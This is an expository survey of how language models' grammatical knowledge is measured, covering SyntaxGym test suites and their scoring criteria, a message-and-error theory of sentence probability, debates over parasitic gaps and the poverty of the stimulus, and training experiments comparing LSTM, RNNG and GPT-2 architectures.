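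Counting the possible orders of the four values puts chance between 25% and 33%. It is a range because in two of the orders, those with S_A highest and S_D lowest, the result depends on whether the gap between the top two values is larger than the gap between the bottom two. If the four values are independent draws from the same normal distribution, each gap is equally likely to be the larger, so chance is 7/24, or about 29%. Tuckute and Ikhofua's slides give 25% for the "kicked" suites, the bottom of this range.

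### Gross Syntactic Expectation

Some words create an expectation of a large piece of sentence much later on. "After" at the beginning of a sentence means that the clause it introduces is not the main one, so a main clause has to follow. Hu and colleagues call this gross syntactic expectation, and label the same group "Gross Syntactic State" in their charts. Its four suites are all on subordination:

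- A (one clause, without "After"): The minister praised the building.
- B (one clause, with "After"): \*After the minister praised the building.
- C (two clauses, without "After"): ??The minister praised the building, it started to rain.
- D (two clauses, with "After"): After the minister praised the building, it started to rain.

(Two question marks indicate that a sentence is odd but not clearly ungrammatical.) The criterion is:

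S_A(full stop) < S_B(full stop) and S_D(second clause) < S_C(second clause)

"After" must make it less probable that the sentence stops at "building" and more probable that another clause follows.

Hu and colleagues describe the criterion correctly in words, but the formula in the published appendix requires P_D < P_C for the second clause, which would mean that "After" makes a second clause less probable. The inequality would be right for surprisals, so they may have written P where they meant S. The formula in the released files has the correct direction, so the mistake doesn't affect scores from those files. The paper gives no chance level for these suites, but it is 25% because the two comparisons share no values.

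To pass, a model has to keep track of the first word through the whole first clause. A model that uses only the last four words sees "minister praised the building" before the full stop in both A and B. It therefore gives the full stop the same surprisal in each and fails the item.

The other three suites make the first clause longer. One adds "in the dark suit and white tie" after the minister and "on the town's main square" after the building. The other two add relative clauses, such as "who the mayor had invited", which contain their own verbs. A model that has learned only that a sentence can end once it has a verb would be more likely to end these sentences too early.

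A model could pass without representing one clause as subordinate to the other. The measured region of the second clause begins with a comma, and English sentences that begin with "After" or "Because" often have a comma in the middle. A model could pass the comparison between C and D through this association alone. Success on the comparison between A and B is harder to explain this way, although a model might have learned that sentences beginning with "After" tend to be long.

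### Center Embedding

Center embedding places a phrase in the middle of another phrase of the same type. In the following pair, a clause about the artist interrupts the clause about the painting:

- A: The painting that the artist painted deteriorated.
- B: ??The painting that the artist deteriorated painted.

The nouns come in the order "painting", "artist", and their verbs have to come in the reverse order. Hu and colleagues argue that a model needs something like a stack to handle this, meaning a memory from which the item stored last comes out first. The criterion has only one inequality:

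S_A(painted deteriorated) < S_B(deteriorated painted)

To pass, a model must give the two verbs together a higher probability in the correct order than in the wrong one. There are two possible orders, so chance is 50%. The second suite adds "who lived long ago" after "the artist" to increase the distance between the nouns and their verbs.

Because both sentences contain the same words, verb frequency cancels out. A model that did not use the context would give both orders the same total and fail every item, since the released formula does not count ties as correct. A model that retained both nouns but not their order might put the verbs in the order of the nouns, with "deteriorated" first.

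Grammatical categories don't distinguish the two orders, since both have two nouns followed by two verbs. *syntaxgym hexatagged*, a copy of the suites that also labels each word's grammatical relation, gives the same labels to "The computer that the secretary bought crashed" and "The computer that the secretary crashed bought". The first order is better because secretaries buy computers and computers crash. The suites therefore also test knowledge of what verbs mean and which of them can take an object, and a model might fail because it has not learned, for example, that artists paint.

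The items also differ in where the problem appears. "The painting that the artist deteriorated" stops making sense at its first verb, but "The shirt that the man ripped bought" makes sense until its second verb, "bought". Adding the surprisals of both verbs covers both cases.

These are also the only suites in which linking a verb to the nearest noun helps a model. In the Agreement suites, the noun closest to the verb is a distractor. Here, the noun closest to the first verb is its subject, and any model that has learned what artists do will assign a higher probability to "the artist painted" than to "the artist deteriorated". Such a model could often pass without connecting "deteriorated" to "painting". Each test sentence also has only two nouns and two verbs, so a test of whether a model has something like a stack would need sentences with three or more levels.

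### Long-Distance Dependencies

Two of the eight suites in this group use the pseudo-cleft, a construction that puts one part of a sentence at the end for emphasis. These are the suites that Hu and colleagues created themselves:

- A ("did" with a verb phrase): What the worker did was board the plane.
- B ("did" with a noun phrase): ?What the worker did was the plane.
- C ("repaired" with a noun phrase): What the worker repaired was the plane.
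- D ("repaired" with a verb phrase): \*What the worker repaired was board the plane.

If the verb before "was" is "did", a verb phrase can follow. If it is an ordinary verb such as "repaired", its object has to follow, and that must be a noun phrase. The model has to keep this information until after "was", and in the harder suite there are several words in between, as in "What he did after coming in from the rain was eat a hot meal". The criterion is:

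S_D(board the plane) + S_B(the plane) > S_A(board the plane) + S_C(the plane)

The two mismatched endings must have a higher total surprisal than the two matched ones. If the surprisals are in random order, the chance of this is 50%.

Hu and colleagues used a sum because sentence B is not always wrong. "What the worker did was the plane" can mean that the plane was the worker's job. But with a sum, an item can pass even when one of its two halves is reversed. If the mismatch adds 6 bits to the surprisal of "board the plane" but "the plane" is 2 bits less surprising after "did" than after "repaired", the total is still 4 bits in the right direction.

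The sum has another advantage that they do not mention. In "What the novelist wrote … was the book", "wrote" makes "book" more probable, apart from grammar. This helps a model in the noun-phrase comparison, since "book" is less expected after "did". But "wrote" also makes "book" more probable in the ungrammatical "What the novelist wrote … was borrow the book", which counts against the model in the verb-phrase comparison. These effects roughly cancel in the sum. If the two comparisons were separate requirements, a model could pass the noun-phrase one just by associating writing with books.

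At least two items in the harder suite wrongly begin with "Who". For example, "Who the mother did after she got home … was hug the baby" is supposed to be grammatical, but a pseudo-cleft about an action has to begin with "What".

The remaining six suites test filler-gap dependencies. In "I know what our uncle grabbed", the word "what" stands for the thing grabbed, and nothing follows "grabbed" in the place where an object would normally be. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. Each needs the other:

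- A: I know that our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests.
- B: \*I know what our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests.
- C: ??I know that our uncle grabbed in front of the guests.
- D: I know what our uncle grabbed in front of the guests.

The criterion is:

S_B(the food) > S_A(the food) and S_C(words after the gap) > S_D(words after the gap)

"What" must make an object after "grabbed" more surprising and a missing object less surprising. The two comparisons are independent, so chance is 25%. The verbs must require an object, because sentence C would be acceptable with a verb like "ate".

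Three of the suites put the gap in the position of the subject, the object, or the noun after a preposition. Two more put extra clauses between the filler and the gap, since English allows any number of them. In one item with four levels of clauses, 17 words separate "what" from its gap. A model with a short memory would pass the first three suites and fail these two.

When the gap is the subject, the dependency is hardly long-distance, since "who" and "grabbed" are adjacent. A model could learn from pairs of neighbouring words that "who grabbed" is common and "that grabbed" is rare. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy later prevented this in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2021) by putting a short phrase such as "without thinking" after the filler.

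The "fgd_hierarchy" suite, which the appendix leaves out, tests whether a model predicts a gap in a place that the filler can reach. In "The fact that my brother said who his friend trusted surprised my daughter", the gap after "trusted" is in the same clause as "who". Other versions fill this gap and leave one after "surprised", in the main clause, where "who" cannot license it. A model that let any earlier "who" license any later gap could not use "who" to tell the two positions apart.

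### Do the filler-gap suites test grammar?

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, argue that some of the filler-gap suites are unsuitable for judging a model's syntax. They had strengthened three attention heads in Pythia 1B, which raised its scores on many of the suites but not on the one with subject gaps, and they suspected that the suite's criterion was part of the reason. One of their examples from that suite is "You remember who the businessman showed the presentation to the visitors after lunch". The sentence is ungrammatical, but the suite measures the surprisal of "the businessman". A model that reads from left to right has seen only "You remember who" before that point, and the sentence could still continue grammatically, as in "You remember who the businessman hired". They think the surprisals at such points may therefore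 not reflect the model's judgement of what is grammatical.

The objection is too broad as they state it. They point out that none of the strings before the measured words are ungrammatical, but this is also true of the Agreement suites. "The farmer near the clerks" is a grammatical opening, and only the measured word, "know", makes the sentence ungrammatical. The important question is whether the measured words themselves rule out every grammatical continuation.

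By that standard, the objection applies to the half of the criterion where the filler is present but the gap is not. There the measured words don't rule out a grammatical sentence, since "I know what our uncle grabbed the food" can continue with "with". When the gap is present but the filler is missing, the measured words do rule one out, or nearly so, since "You remember that showed" has hardly any grammatical continuation.

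Wilcox and colleagues had already accepted this point in 2021. In a footnote, they say that grammar alone does not require a filled position to be surprising after a filler. The surprise also depends on the statistical knowledge that the gap is likely to be in that position if it has not come earlier. They conclude that a strong effect is evidence that a model has learned the right rule, but that a model without the effect may still have learned it. More generally, they say that their results show whether a model's incremental predictions are consistent with its having learned the right generalisation, and are not grammaticality judgements. Human readers have such expectations too, and they slow down at an object that fills the place where they expected a gap.

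The probability of a noun phrase can differ between two grammatical openings. Suppose that in some model it is 80% after "You remember that" and 40% after "You remember who", where a verb often comes next. "The businessman" is then one bit more surprising after "who", and the model passes this half of the criterion. If the training text had many questions like "who the businessman hired", and the probability after "who" were also 80% as a result, the difference would disappear. The model might then fail, even though it had learned the same rule about fillers and gaps.

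The reply justifies the suites as tests of expectations, but it doesn't fully justify the way they are scored. Wilcox and colleagues measured the size of each effect and tested whether fillers and gaps interacted over 63 sentences. They didn't use a pass rate because they thought a model shouldn't count as right for assigning probabilities of .5001 and .4999. All four of their neural networks, including GPT-3, showed the interaction, but the five-word model did not. In one LSTM, a filler lowered the surprisal of the words after a subject gap by about 4 bits.

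Under the suites' criterion, a model fails an item if either comparison goes the wrong way. A failure at a filled position, where the model may have good reasons not to be surprised, counts as much as a failure at an unlicensed gap, which is an actual violation. A high score on a filler-gap suite is therefore better evidence that a model has learned the dependency than a low score is that it hasn't. If a model scores badly, a researcher should check whether it fails on unlicensed gaps before drawing that conclusion.

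## What a higher probability does and does not show about grammar

All the tests described so far rely on the assumption that a model has learned something about grammar if it gives the grammatical member of a matched pair the higher probability. For years, researchers gave only brief, informal reasons for this assumption. In their 2025 paper on string probability, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues gave a formal argument for it and showed when the assumption fails.

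### Messages and errors

Their theory starts from the way text comes about. A writer has a message to express and puts it into words, usually correctly but occasionally with a mistake. Let m be the message, and let g be 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. The probability of a string of words s is then a sum over all possible messages and both values of g:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

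P(m) is the probability that somebody wants to express m. P(g | m) is the probability that they do so with an error or without one, as specified by g, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the resulting words are s. To keep the mathematics simple, the theory assumes each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages.

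A grammatical string gets nearly all of its probability from its own message. An ungrammatical string has no message of its own, so its probability comes from the slips of people who meant something similar. Let ε be the probability of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make at that point. Suppose that s is grammatical, that s′ is the same sentence with one mistake, and that no other message is so close to s′. Then the sum reduces to approximately:

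log₂ P(s) ≈ log₂ P(m) and log₂ P(s′) ≈ log₂ P(m) − log₂(K/ε)

The message has the same effect on both, so it cancels when we subtract. The ungrammatical sentence has a surprisal log₂(K/ε) bits higher. If writers make an error in one sentence out of 100 and there are ten errors to choose from, K/ε is 1,000 and the difference is about 10 bits. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

If the two sentences have different messages, the difference in surprisal also includes the difference in how likely the messages are, which can easily be more than 10 bits. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is better English than "\*He went to the store herself", but people write about an unnamed man much more often than about somebody called Cordelia. A model that gave the second sentence the higher probability might still have learned how "herself" works.

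The paper's main example uses the eight strings formed by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People mostly write about one particular moon, less often about an unspecified moon, and rarely about several. GPT-2's surprisals reflected both grammar and message. Grammatical strings had lower surprisals on average than ungrammatical ones, but strings about a single moon also tended to have lower surprisals. As a result, the grammatical "The moons emerge" had a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "\*The moon emerge".

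This can happen because "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", and gets some probability from each. Under the theory, "The moon emerge" is more probable than "The moons emerge" if the message about one moon is more than about K/ε times as probable as the message about several. With the numbers above, K/ε is 1,000.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues also apply their definition of a minimal pair inconsistently in this example. They define it as two strings that differ by one error, where the ungrammatical string almost certainly expresses the same message as the grammatical one. They then count seven minimal pairs among the moon strings, including "The moons emerge" and "\*The moon emerge". This pair should not count under their definition, because somebody who wrote "The moon emerge" almost certainly meant "The moon emerges". Changing a single word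 is therefore not enough to make a pair fair. This is less of a problem for the agreement suites, since one farmer and several farmers are about equally likely topics.

### Three predictions and their tests

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derived three predictions from the theory and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese, including pairs from BLiMP and SyntaxGym. They used two models for each language, the largest being Llama-3-70B.

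The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because both depend on the shared message. They were strongly correlated in both languages, but less so when the sentences differed more in meaning, which the researchers measured as the distance between numerical representations of the sentences from a separate model. This is weak evidence, though, because two sentences that share nearly all their words will have similar probabilities in almost any model, including one that has learned no grammar.

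The second prediction, which is harder to satisfy by accident, is that the difference in log-probability within a pair should track the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The English pairs came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped the quarter of the pairs that differed most in wording, such as one that matched a sentence about falling apples with "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". In the remaining pairs, the two differences were correlated in both languages. The theory also implies that this correlation should weaken as the sentences in a pair become less similar in meaning, which happened in English but not clearly in Chinese. The Chinese set had only 213 pairs, and the researchers suggest that the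 Chinese sentence representations may also have been worse.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues' third prediction was that scores might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not in pairs, because sentences drawn at random have different messages. They measured the separation with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is how often a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. It is 0.5 if the scores are useless and 1 if they separate the two groups perfectly. In English, the only language they tested, the AUC never exceeded 0.75 for either model, even after corrections for length and word frequency. When they compared each grammatical sentence with its own partner, the models were right about 80% of the time.

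Both figures measure how often a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one, so they can be compared, and matching the messages improved on the best unmatched result by only about five percentage points. The comparison is rough, because the mixed set also included sentences that had no partners. The theory's prediction is also loose. How well the groups separate depends on how much the messages vary, so a high AUC would not have refuted the theory. The correlation with human ratings is better evidence for it.

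### The case against reading grammar from probability

The critics' central point is that people can recognize an ungrammatical sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", without seeing a correct version. Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argue that if language models need a comparison, they already differ from people. They add that if probability did reveal grammaticality, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

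The linguist Roni Katzir goes further, holding that the distinction between what is likely and what is grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), Lan, Chemla and Katzir give an example of each kind of mismatch. "Splat" is grammatical but very unlikely after "John would like to eat a freshly made", and "is" is likely but ungrammatical after "The keys to the cabinet". People also make the second mistake when they are distracted or in a hurry, but less often when they have time. Lan and colleagues argue that distraction and hurry can't explain a model's mistakes, so if it gives the wrong verb the higher probability, its knowledge is at fault.

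Some critics (Lan and colleagues, and Danny Fox and Katzir in another 2024 paper) accept that probability and grammaticality sometimes match closely enough for comparing minimal pairs to be informative.

The demand for a threshold is the weakest part of the case. Probabilities add up to 1, so only finitely many strings can be above any threshold greater than zero. For example, at most 1,000 strings can each have a probability above 1/1,000. But there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, because they can be of any length. Any ungrammatical string with a non-zero probability is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones. This would be true even of a model that predicted English text perfectly, so the lack of a threshold cannot show that a model has learned no grammar. The argument applies only to raw probability. A score that corrected for length and word choice could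 in principle have a threshold, but none of the corrections that Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tried separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well.

They also ask why language models almost always write grammatical sentences when their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings so badly. The same reasoning helps answer this. In the theory, ungrammatical strings have a total probability of only about ε. A model that samples from this distribution will seldom produce one, even though some ungrammatical strings about common topics are more probable than many grammatical strings about rare topics.

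Katzir's objection is harder to answer. In the equation, g describes how the text was produced, and a model need not have a separate internal quantity that corresponds to it. A network could learn to match P(s) closely, pass every minimal pair, and still have no way to tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one. The theory explains why a higher probability within a good pair is evidence that the model has learned the regularities that grammar produces in text, but it doesn't show that the model distinguishes grammaticality from likelihood. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look inside the network, for example by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect ungrammatical sentences from its internal activity.

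### Asking a model for its judgment

Another way to test a model is to ask it whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists ask people. Dentella, Günther and Leivada did this with three language models in 2023. According to their summary, which Bownds (2023) reposted on a blog as *Large Language Models are not yet providing theories of human language*, the models were close to chance on some judgment tasks, gave unstable answers and were biased towards saying yes.

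Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that asking models whether sentences are grammatical underestimates what they have learned, and cite a 2023 paper by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy in support. To answer correctly, a model must have learned what "grammatical" means and how to answer questions truthfully, as well as the grammar itself. A model whose training text never included the word "grammatical" could have learned the grammar and still be unable to answer. The bias towards yes can also hide what a model has learned, because a model that always answers yes scores 50% on a test where half the sentences are grammatical.

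Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object in *Reply to Hu et al* that this applies different standards to people and models, and so overestimates the models. The people judged one sentence at a time, while the models had the easier task of ranking two. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues answer that a fair test has to suit the kind of subject being tested.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Researchers should ask the model about sentences if they want to know whether it can do what a person does when asked. Its probabilities are more direct evidence of which regularities it has learned from text, because a wrong answer to a question can have causes unrelated to grammar. But if researchers can use the squirrel argument to replace any test a model fails with one that suits it better, no result can count against the model. They need to choose the test and the success criterion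 before they see the scores, because that choice can affect the conclusion, as the next dispute shows.

### Two verdicts on filler-gap dependencies

Many linguists believe that children know more grammar than the speech around them could teach, and that some of it must therefore be innate. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A common example is the island, a part of a sentence where a gap cannot be linked to a filler outside it, such as "what". "\*I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured last night" is ungrammatical because the gap after "devoured" is inside a clause that describes the lion. English speakers agree on this, though nobody teaches it to them.

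Language models can be used to test the argument because they learn from text without built-in rules about islands. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that their four networks had learned the filler-gap dependency and most of the island constraints. The network with the least training text did about as well as GPT-3. It was trained on about 90 million words and word pieces, roughly what a child hears by the age of eight.

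Lan and colleagues replied with two constructions in which one gap makes another possible. The first is the parasitic gap:

- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.
- \*I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon.

In the first sentence, John's talking to somebody will annoy that same person. The sentence has gaps after "talking to" and "annoy". The first gap is inside the subject, which is normally an island, and is acceptable only because of the second gap. The other construction is across-the-board movement, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", where both phrases joined by "and" need a gap.

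One study tested seven models on 8,064 sets of parasitic-gap sentences and 6,624 sets of across-the-board sentences. By its first criterion, a model passes a set if, after the shared opening, the word that shows there is a gap ("soon") has a lower surprisal than the word that fills it ("you"). GPT-3 passed 40.9% of the parasitic-gap sets and 71.6% of the across-the-board sets. The other models passed at most 18.1% and 30.1%, respectively. In most cases, the models gave the ungrammatical continuation the higher probability.

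The direct criterion compares two different words, and "you" may be more probable than "soon" for reasons unrelated to gaps. Lan and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, called difference-in-differences. It requires the model's preference for a gap to be stronger after "who" than after "that", whatever the preference is to begin with. This criterion is closely related to the one for the filler-gap suites in SyntaxGym. Using the earlier labels, A and B are the sentences with the object in place and C and D the ones with a gap, and "what" appears in B and D. The second criterion is:

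S_B − S_D > S_A − S_C, which is the same as (S_B − S_A) + (S_C − S_D) > 0

The suites require both of the differences in brackets to be above zero. Difference-in-differences is easier to meet because it requires only that their sum be above zero. A model that orders the surprisals at random would meet it 50% of the time, compared with 25% for the suites' criterion.

Almost every model scored higher on the second criterion, but only GPT-3 and GPT-j, another large model, did convincingly well. Both had trained on far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime. The researchers concluded that the results did not justify rejecting the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

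Lan and colleagues then added 200 example sentences for each construction to the Wikipedia training text of one of their transformers and retrained it. The new sentences were simpler than the test sentences, so the network could not pass by memorising them. On difference-in-differences, its score rose from 56.7% to 97.2% for across-the-board movement and from 14.4% to 65.5% for parasitic gaps. On the direct criterion, the parasitic-gap score rose only from 1.3% to 5.3%. They take the improvement as tentative evidence that the original text contained too little information about these constructions, and that the network's design was not the only obstacle. They trained the network from only one random starting point.

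The score of 14.4% is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the network's errors were systematic. It may have learned the basic dependency too rigidly, as a rule that each "who" goes with one gap, which would make it assign a low probability to a second gap after "talking to". A network that had learned nothing about fillers would probably have scored higher.

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, argue that the test sentences and the criterion caused much of the failure. (APS stands for the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.) They show GPT-2's surprisals, in bits, for one of Lan and colleagues' items:

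| Opening | "you" (no gap) | "soon" (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother … | 4.14 | 22.98 |
| I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother … | 5.77 | 23.34 |

On the direct criterion, the model fails by 18.84 bits. Pistotti and colleagues think this may well be because "soon" is a much rarer word than "you", but that can't be the whole explanation, since 18.84 bits is a ratio of about 470,000 to 1 and "you" is not that much more common. Most of the difference probably comes from how seldom an adverb directly follows a verb like "bother". Either way, the direct criterion mostly measures something other than knowledge of parasitic gaps. The item also fails on difference-in-differences, but only by 1.27 bits. After "who", "soon" is 0.36 bits less surprising, as it should be, but "you" is 1.63 bits less surprising when it should be more surprising.

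Pistotti and colleagues used another AI model, Gemini 2.5, to write new sentences such as "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely", and checked them by hand. GPT-2 did much better on the 33 sets that they kept:

| Criterion | Lan and colleagues' sentences | Pistotti and colleagues' sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: gap beats object after "who" | 5.6% | 51.5% |
| Difference-in-differences | 68.8% | 87.9% |

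Pistotti and colleagues recommend a third method, used by Wilcox and colleagues, which compares the surprisal of the same words after "who" and after "that". GPT-2's average surprisals differed significantly in all four combinations of open and filled gaps. When the second gap was open, the words after it were less surprising after "who" than after "that", by 2.61 bits if the first gap was also open and 3.50 bits if it was filled. When an object filled the second gap, the object was more surprising after "who", by 1.32 bits if the first gap was open and 4.22 bits if it was filled. Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how fillers license gaps, even in these complicated sentences.

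That conclusion is too strong for parasitic gaps. A model could pass all four tests without following the rule that a gap inside the subject is acceptable only if there is another gap outside it. It would pass if an earlier "who" made every later gap more probable and every filled object less probable. Lan and colleagues admit that a model with a similar shortcut could meet their second criterion.

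The four averages also suggest that the first gap weakened GPT-2's expectation of the second. If all four refer to the words at the second gap, as the design suggests, the total effect of "who" was 7.7 bits when the first gap was filled and 3.9 when it was open, although English requires the second gap in both cases. This fits the idea that the model partly treats "who" as used up after one gap.

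Some of Lan and colleagues' sentences may also be ambiguous. "I know whoever John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is good English, with "John's" short for "John is". A model that gave some probability to reading "who" as "whoever" would not assign "you" a high surprisal. The new sentences avoid this problem because "who the story about" has no such reading. But the ambiguity cannot explain most of the failures, because it affects only phrases like "John's talking to", which are three of the 28 subject phrases in the templates that Lan and colleagues print.

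For the argument about innateness, it matters that the new results come from GPT-2, which had trained on the equivalent of about ten human lifetimes of language. They show that the earlier score for GPT-2 was too low, but not that the amount of language a child receives would be enough. Showing that would require using the new sentences to test the networks that had less training, which Pistotti and colleagues suggest as the next step. Even then, some critics would not be persuaded, because of an argument Futrell and Mahowald describe: neural networks could learn to approximate anything, so their success with language is uninformative.

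*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 was asked to judge parasitic-gap sentences, its judgments were nearly perfect in English and strong in Norwegian. All the models in the study also marked down most of the sentences in which a pronoun filled the gap that the parasitic gap depends on. So the newer method of asking models for judgments doesn't always underestimate them, and failure on Lan and colleagues' sentences does not extend to every model or every kind of parasitic gap.

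### Length, word frequency and preceding context

A sentence's probability falls with every word added to it, and falls further if the words are rare. Wilcox and colleagues give an example from one of their LSTMs. "\*Snails died the old" had a total surprisal of 59, but "The ancient crustaceans expired" had 70, because its words are less common. Both have four words, so dividing by length would not help. The same network got Chomsky's famous pair right, with 78 for "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and 100 for the reversed version. (The paper mistakenly says that this makes the ungrammatical sentence more likely.)

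One of the corrections that Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tried, the syntactic log-odds ratio, deals with both length and frequency. For a sentence of N words, it is:

SLOR = (1/N) × Σ [log₂ P(w | C) − log₂ P(w)]

P(w) is the word's frequency in ordinary text, so the formula measures how much the context raises each word's probability above its usual level. A word like "crustaceans" no longer lowers a sentence's score just for being rare. This score and the average log-probability per word separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the other three, but the two groups still overlapped a lot.

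When the sentences in a pair differ in length, the more probable one can have the higher perplexity, because perplexity depends on the average surprisal per word. *BLiMPPI*, a benchmark by Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), contains pairs like "She does not drink milk anymore" and "\*She drinks milk anymore". The researchers count a model as correct if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity, and describe this as the same as having the higher probability. But suppose that the first sentence has a total surprisal of 30 bits over its six words, and the second has 24 bits over its four. The ungrammatical sentence is then 64 times as probable, but the grammatical one has the lower perplexity, with an average of 5 bits per word against 6.

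The message-and-error theory raises another concern about such pairs. Somebody who wrote "She drinks milk anymore" might have meant that she no longer drinks milk and left out a "not", or might have meant that she does drink milk and added "anymore" by mistake. These messages are opposites, so the pair does not hold the message constant.

Preceding text can also change the result in two ways, as the equation shows. First, it can make one message more probable. After a paragraph about Jupiter, "The moons emerge" is no longer unlikely, and GPT-2's mistake on that pair might disappear. Second, it can change how likely errors are. If the text so far is full of mistakes, a good model should assign more probability to further mistakes. Raising ε from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would reduce the gap between the two members of a pair by 3.3 bits without any change in the model's knowledge of grammar. SyntaxGym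 items have no preceding sentences, so scores on them describe a model only at the start of a text.

### Word patterns that a five-word model can exploit

A model may also choose the right sentence because that sentence contains more familiar sequences of words. The standard check is to run an n-gram model, such as the five-word baselines described earlier. The broadest recent test of how much this matters is BLiMPPI, which has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. All of them involve words like "ever" and "anymore", which need a licensing word such as "not". Güven and colleagues made most of the pairs from real sentences, with a program that removed or replaced the licensing word. They tested 14 language models, 12 of them multilingual, and trained five-word models for comparison.

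The five-word models chose the right sentence 63.2% of the time on average, so local word patterns alone gave them some advantage over guessing. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that the five-word models got right and 87.7% on the rest. Güven and colleagues found that whether the five-word models got a pair right was the best predictor of where the multilingual models would make mistakes. The gap narrowed with size within every family of models. In the Gemma family, it fell from 13.1 percentage points in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 2.8 in the largest (27 billion).

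The 87.7% is good evidence that the models had learned more than short word patterns, because these are the pairs where such patterns favoured the wrong sentence or neither. It does not rule out longer patterns. Accuracy fell in every model with more words between the licensing word and "ever" or its equivalent, though it fell less in larger models.

Faulty pairs might account for part of the gap. Native speakers reviewed samples from 17 languages and rejected 9.6% of the pairs they judged (30% in English) because the contrast was not the intended one. The samples deliberately included the pairs on which the models had done worst, and the researchers corrected or dropped the faulty ones. But any that remain are more likely to be among the pairs the five-word model got wrong, since nothing would make it favor the sentence labeled "correct". They probably explain little of the smallest Gemma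 model's 13-point gap, because they should also have widened the largest model's gap, which was under three points.

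## Training experiments on architecture, data size and perplexity

Existing language models differ in architecture, size and training text, so comparing their scores can't show which of these affects syntactic performance. Hu and colleagues therefore trained five architectures on four amounts of text each and tested all 20 combinations on the same suites, along with five models that other groups had released. The models they trained were small even for 2020, and later work at larger scale supports some of their findings and contradicts others.

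### The 2020 experiment

The training text came from newspaper articles of 1987 to 1989. The four training sets had about 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens (here, whole words and punctuation marks), and each set included all the smaller ones. The five designs were:

- an LSTM with two layers of 256 units;
- an ON-LSTM ("ordered neurons"), an LSTM variant with a built-in bias towards hierarchical structure;
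- an RNNG (recurrent neural network grammar), a syntactic language model that predicts each sentence together with its parse tree, and so trained on trees as well as words;
- GPT-2, a transformer design from 2019, trained from scratch;
- a model based on sequences of up to five words, as a baseline.

The ready-made models had trained on much more text. They were the LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues (90 million tokens), Transformer-XL (103 million), a large LSTM called JRNN (800 million), and GPT-2 and GPT-2-XL (40 gigabytes of web text).

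The models' vocabularies also grew with the training data, because Hu and colleagues replaced any word that occurred only once in a training set with a class, such as "unknown word ending in -ed". The vocabulary went from about 24,000 words at the smallest size to 170,000 at the largest, and the LSTM grew with it, from 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 88 million. A larger vocabulary makes prediction harder, since the model has to predict exact words that a smaller vocabulary would replace with a class. A fall in perplexity as the training set grows is therefore a real improvement, but a rise may come from the vocabulary alone.

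These are the perplexities on held-out newspaper text, rounded to whole numbers:

| Model | 1 million tokens | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98 | 66 | 59 | 57 |
| ON-LSTM | 72 | 54 | 56 | 56 |
| RNNG | 122 | 87 | 71 | 70 |
| GPT-2 | 530 | 183 | 37 | 32 |
| Five-word model | 240 | 159 | 126 | 106 |

GPT-2's rank changes the most with the size of the training set. It is worse than the 5-gram model on the two smaller sets and far better than every other model on the two larger ones. It had 124 million parameters at every data size, or 124 per token in the smallest set, and Hu and colleagues suggest that having so many parameters for so little data may explain its poor results on the smaller sets. The two kinds of LSTM hardly improve after 14 million tokens.

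### Lower perplexity without a higher SG score

Perplexity didn't predict how well the RNNG handled syntax. The RNNG had the highest perplexity of the neural models on the two larger training sets, and its perplexity was higher than the LSTM's at every size, yet its SG scores were clearly better than the LSTM's on average. Part of its perplexity is probably an artefact. An RNNG computes a word's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the trees that fit the sentence so far, but in practice the software follows only the most promising trees, so it leaves out some of the probability. This can't explain why the model did better on the suites.

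Excluding GPT-2, Hu and colleagues found no simple relationship between perplexity and SG score, especially among models trained on the same amount of text. GPT-2 is a partial exception because it did poorly on both measures when trained on little text and well on both when trained on more. Perplexity and syntactic performance can therefore improve together when one architecture gets more data, as they tended to in Gulordava and colleagues' experiments, but perplexity is still a poor way to rank different architectures.

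### Architecture against data size

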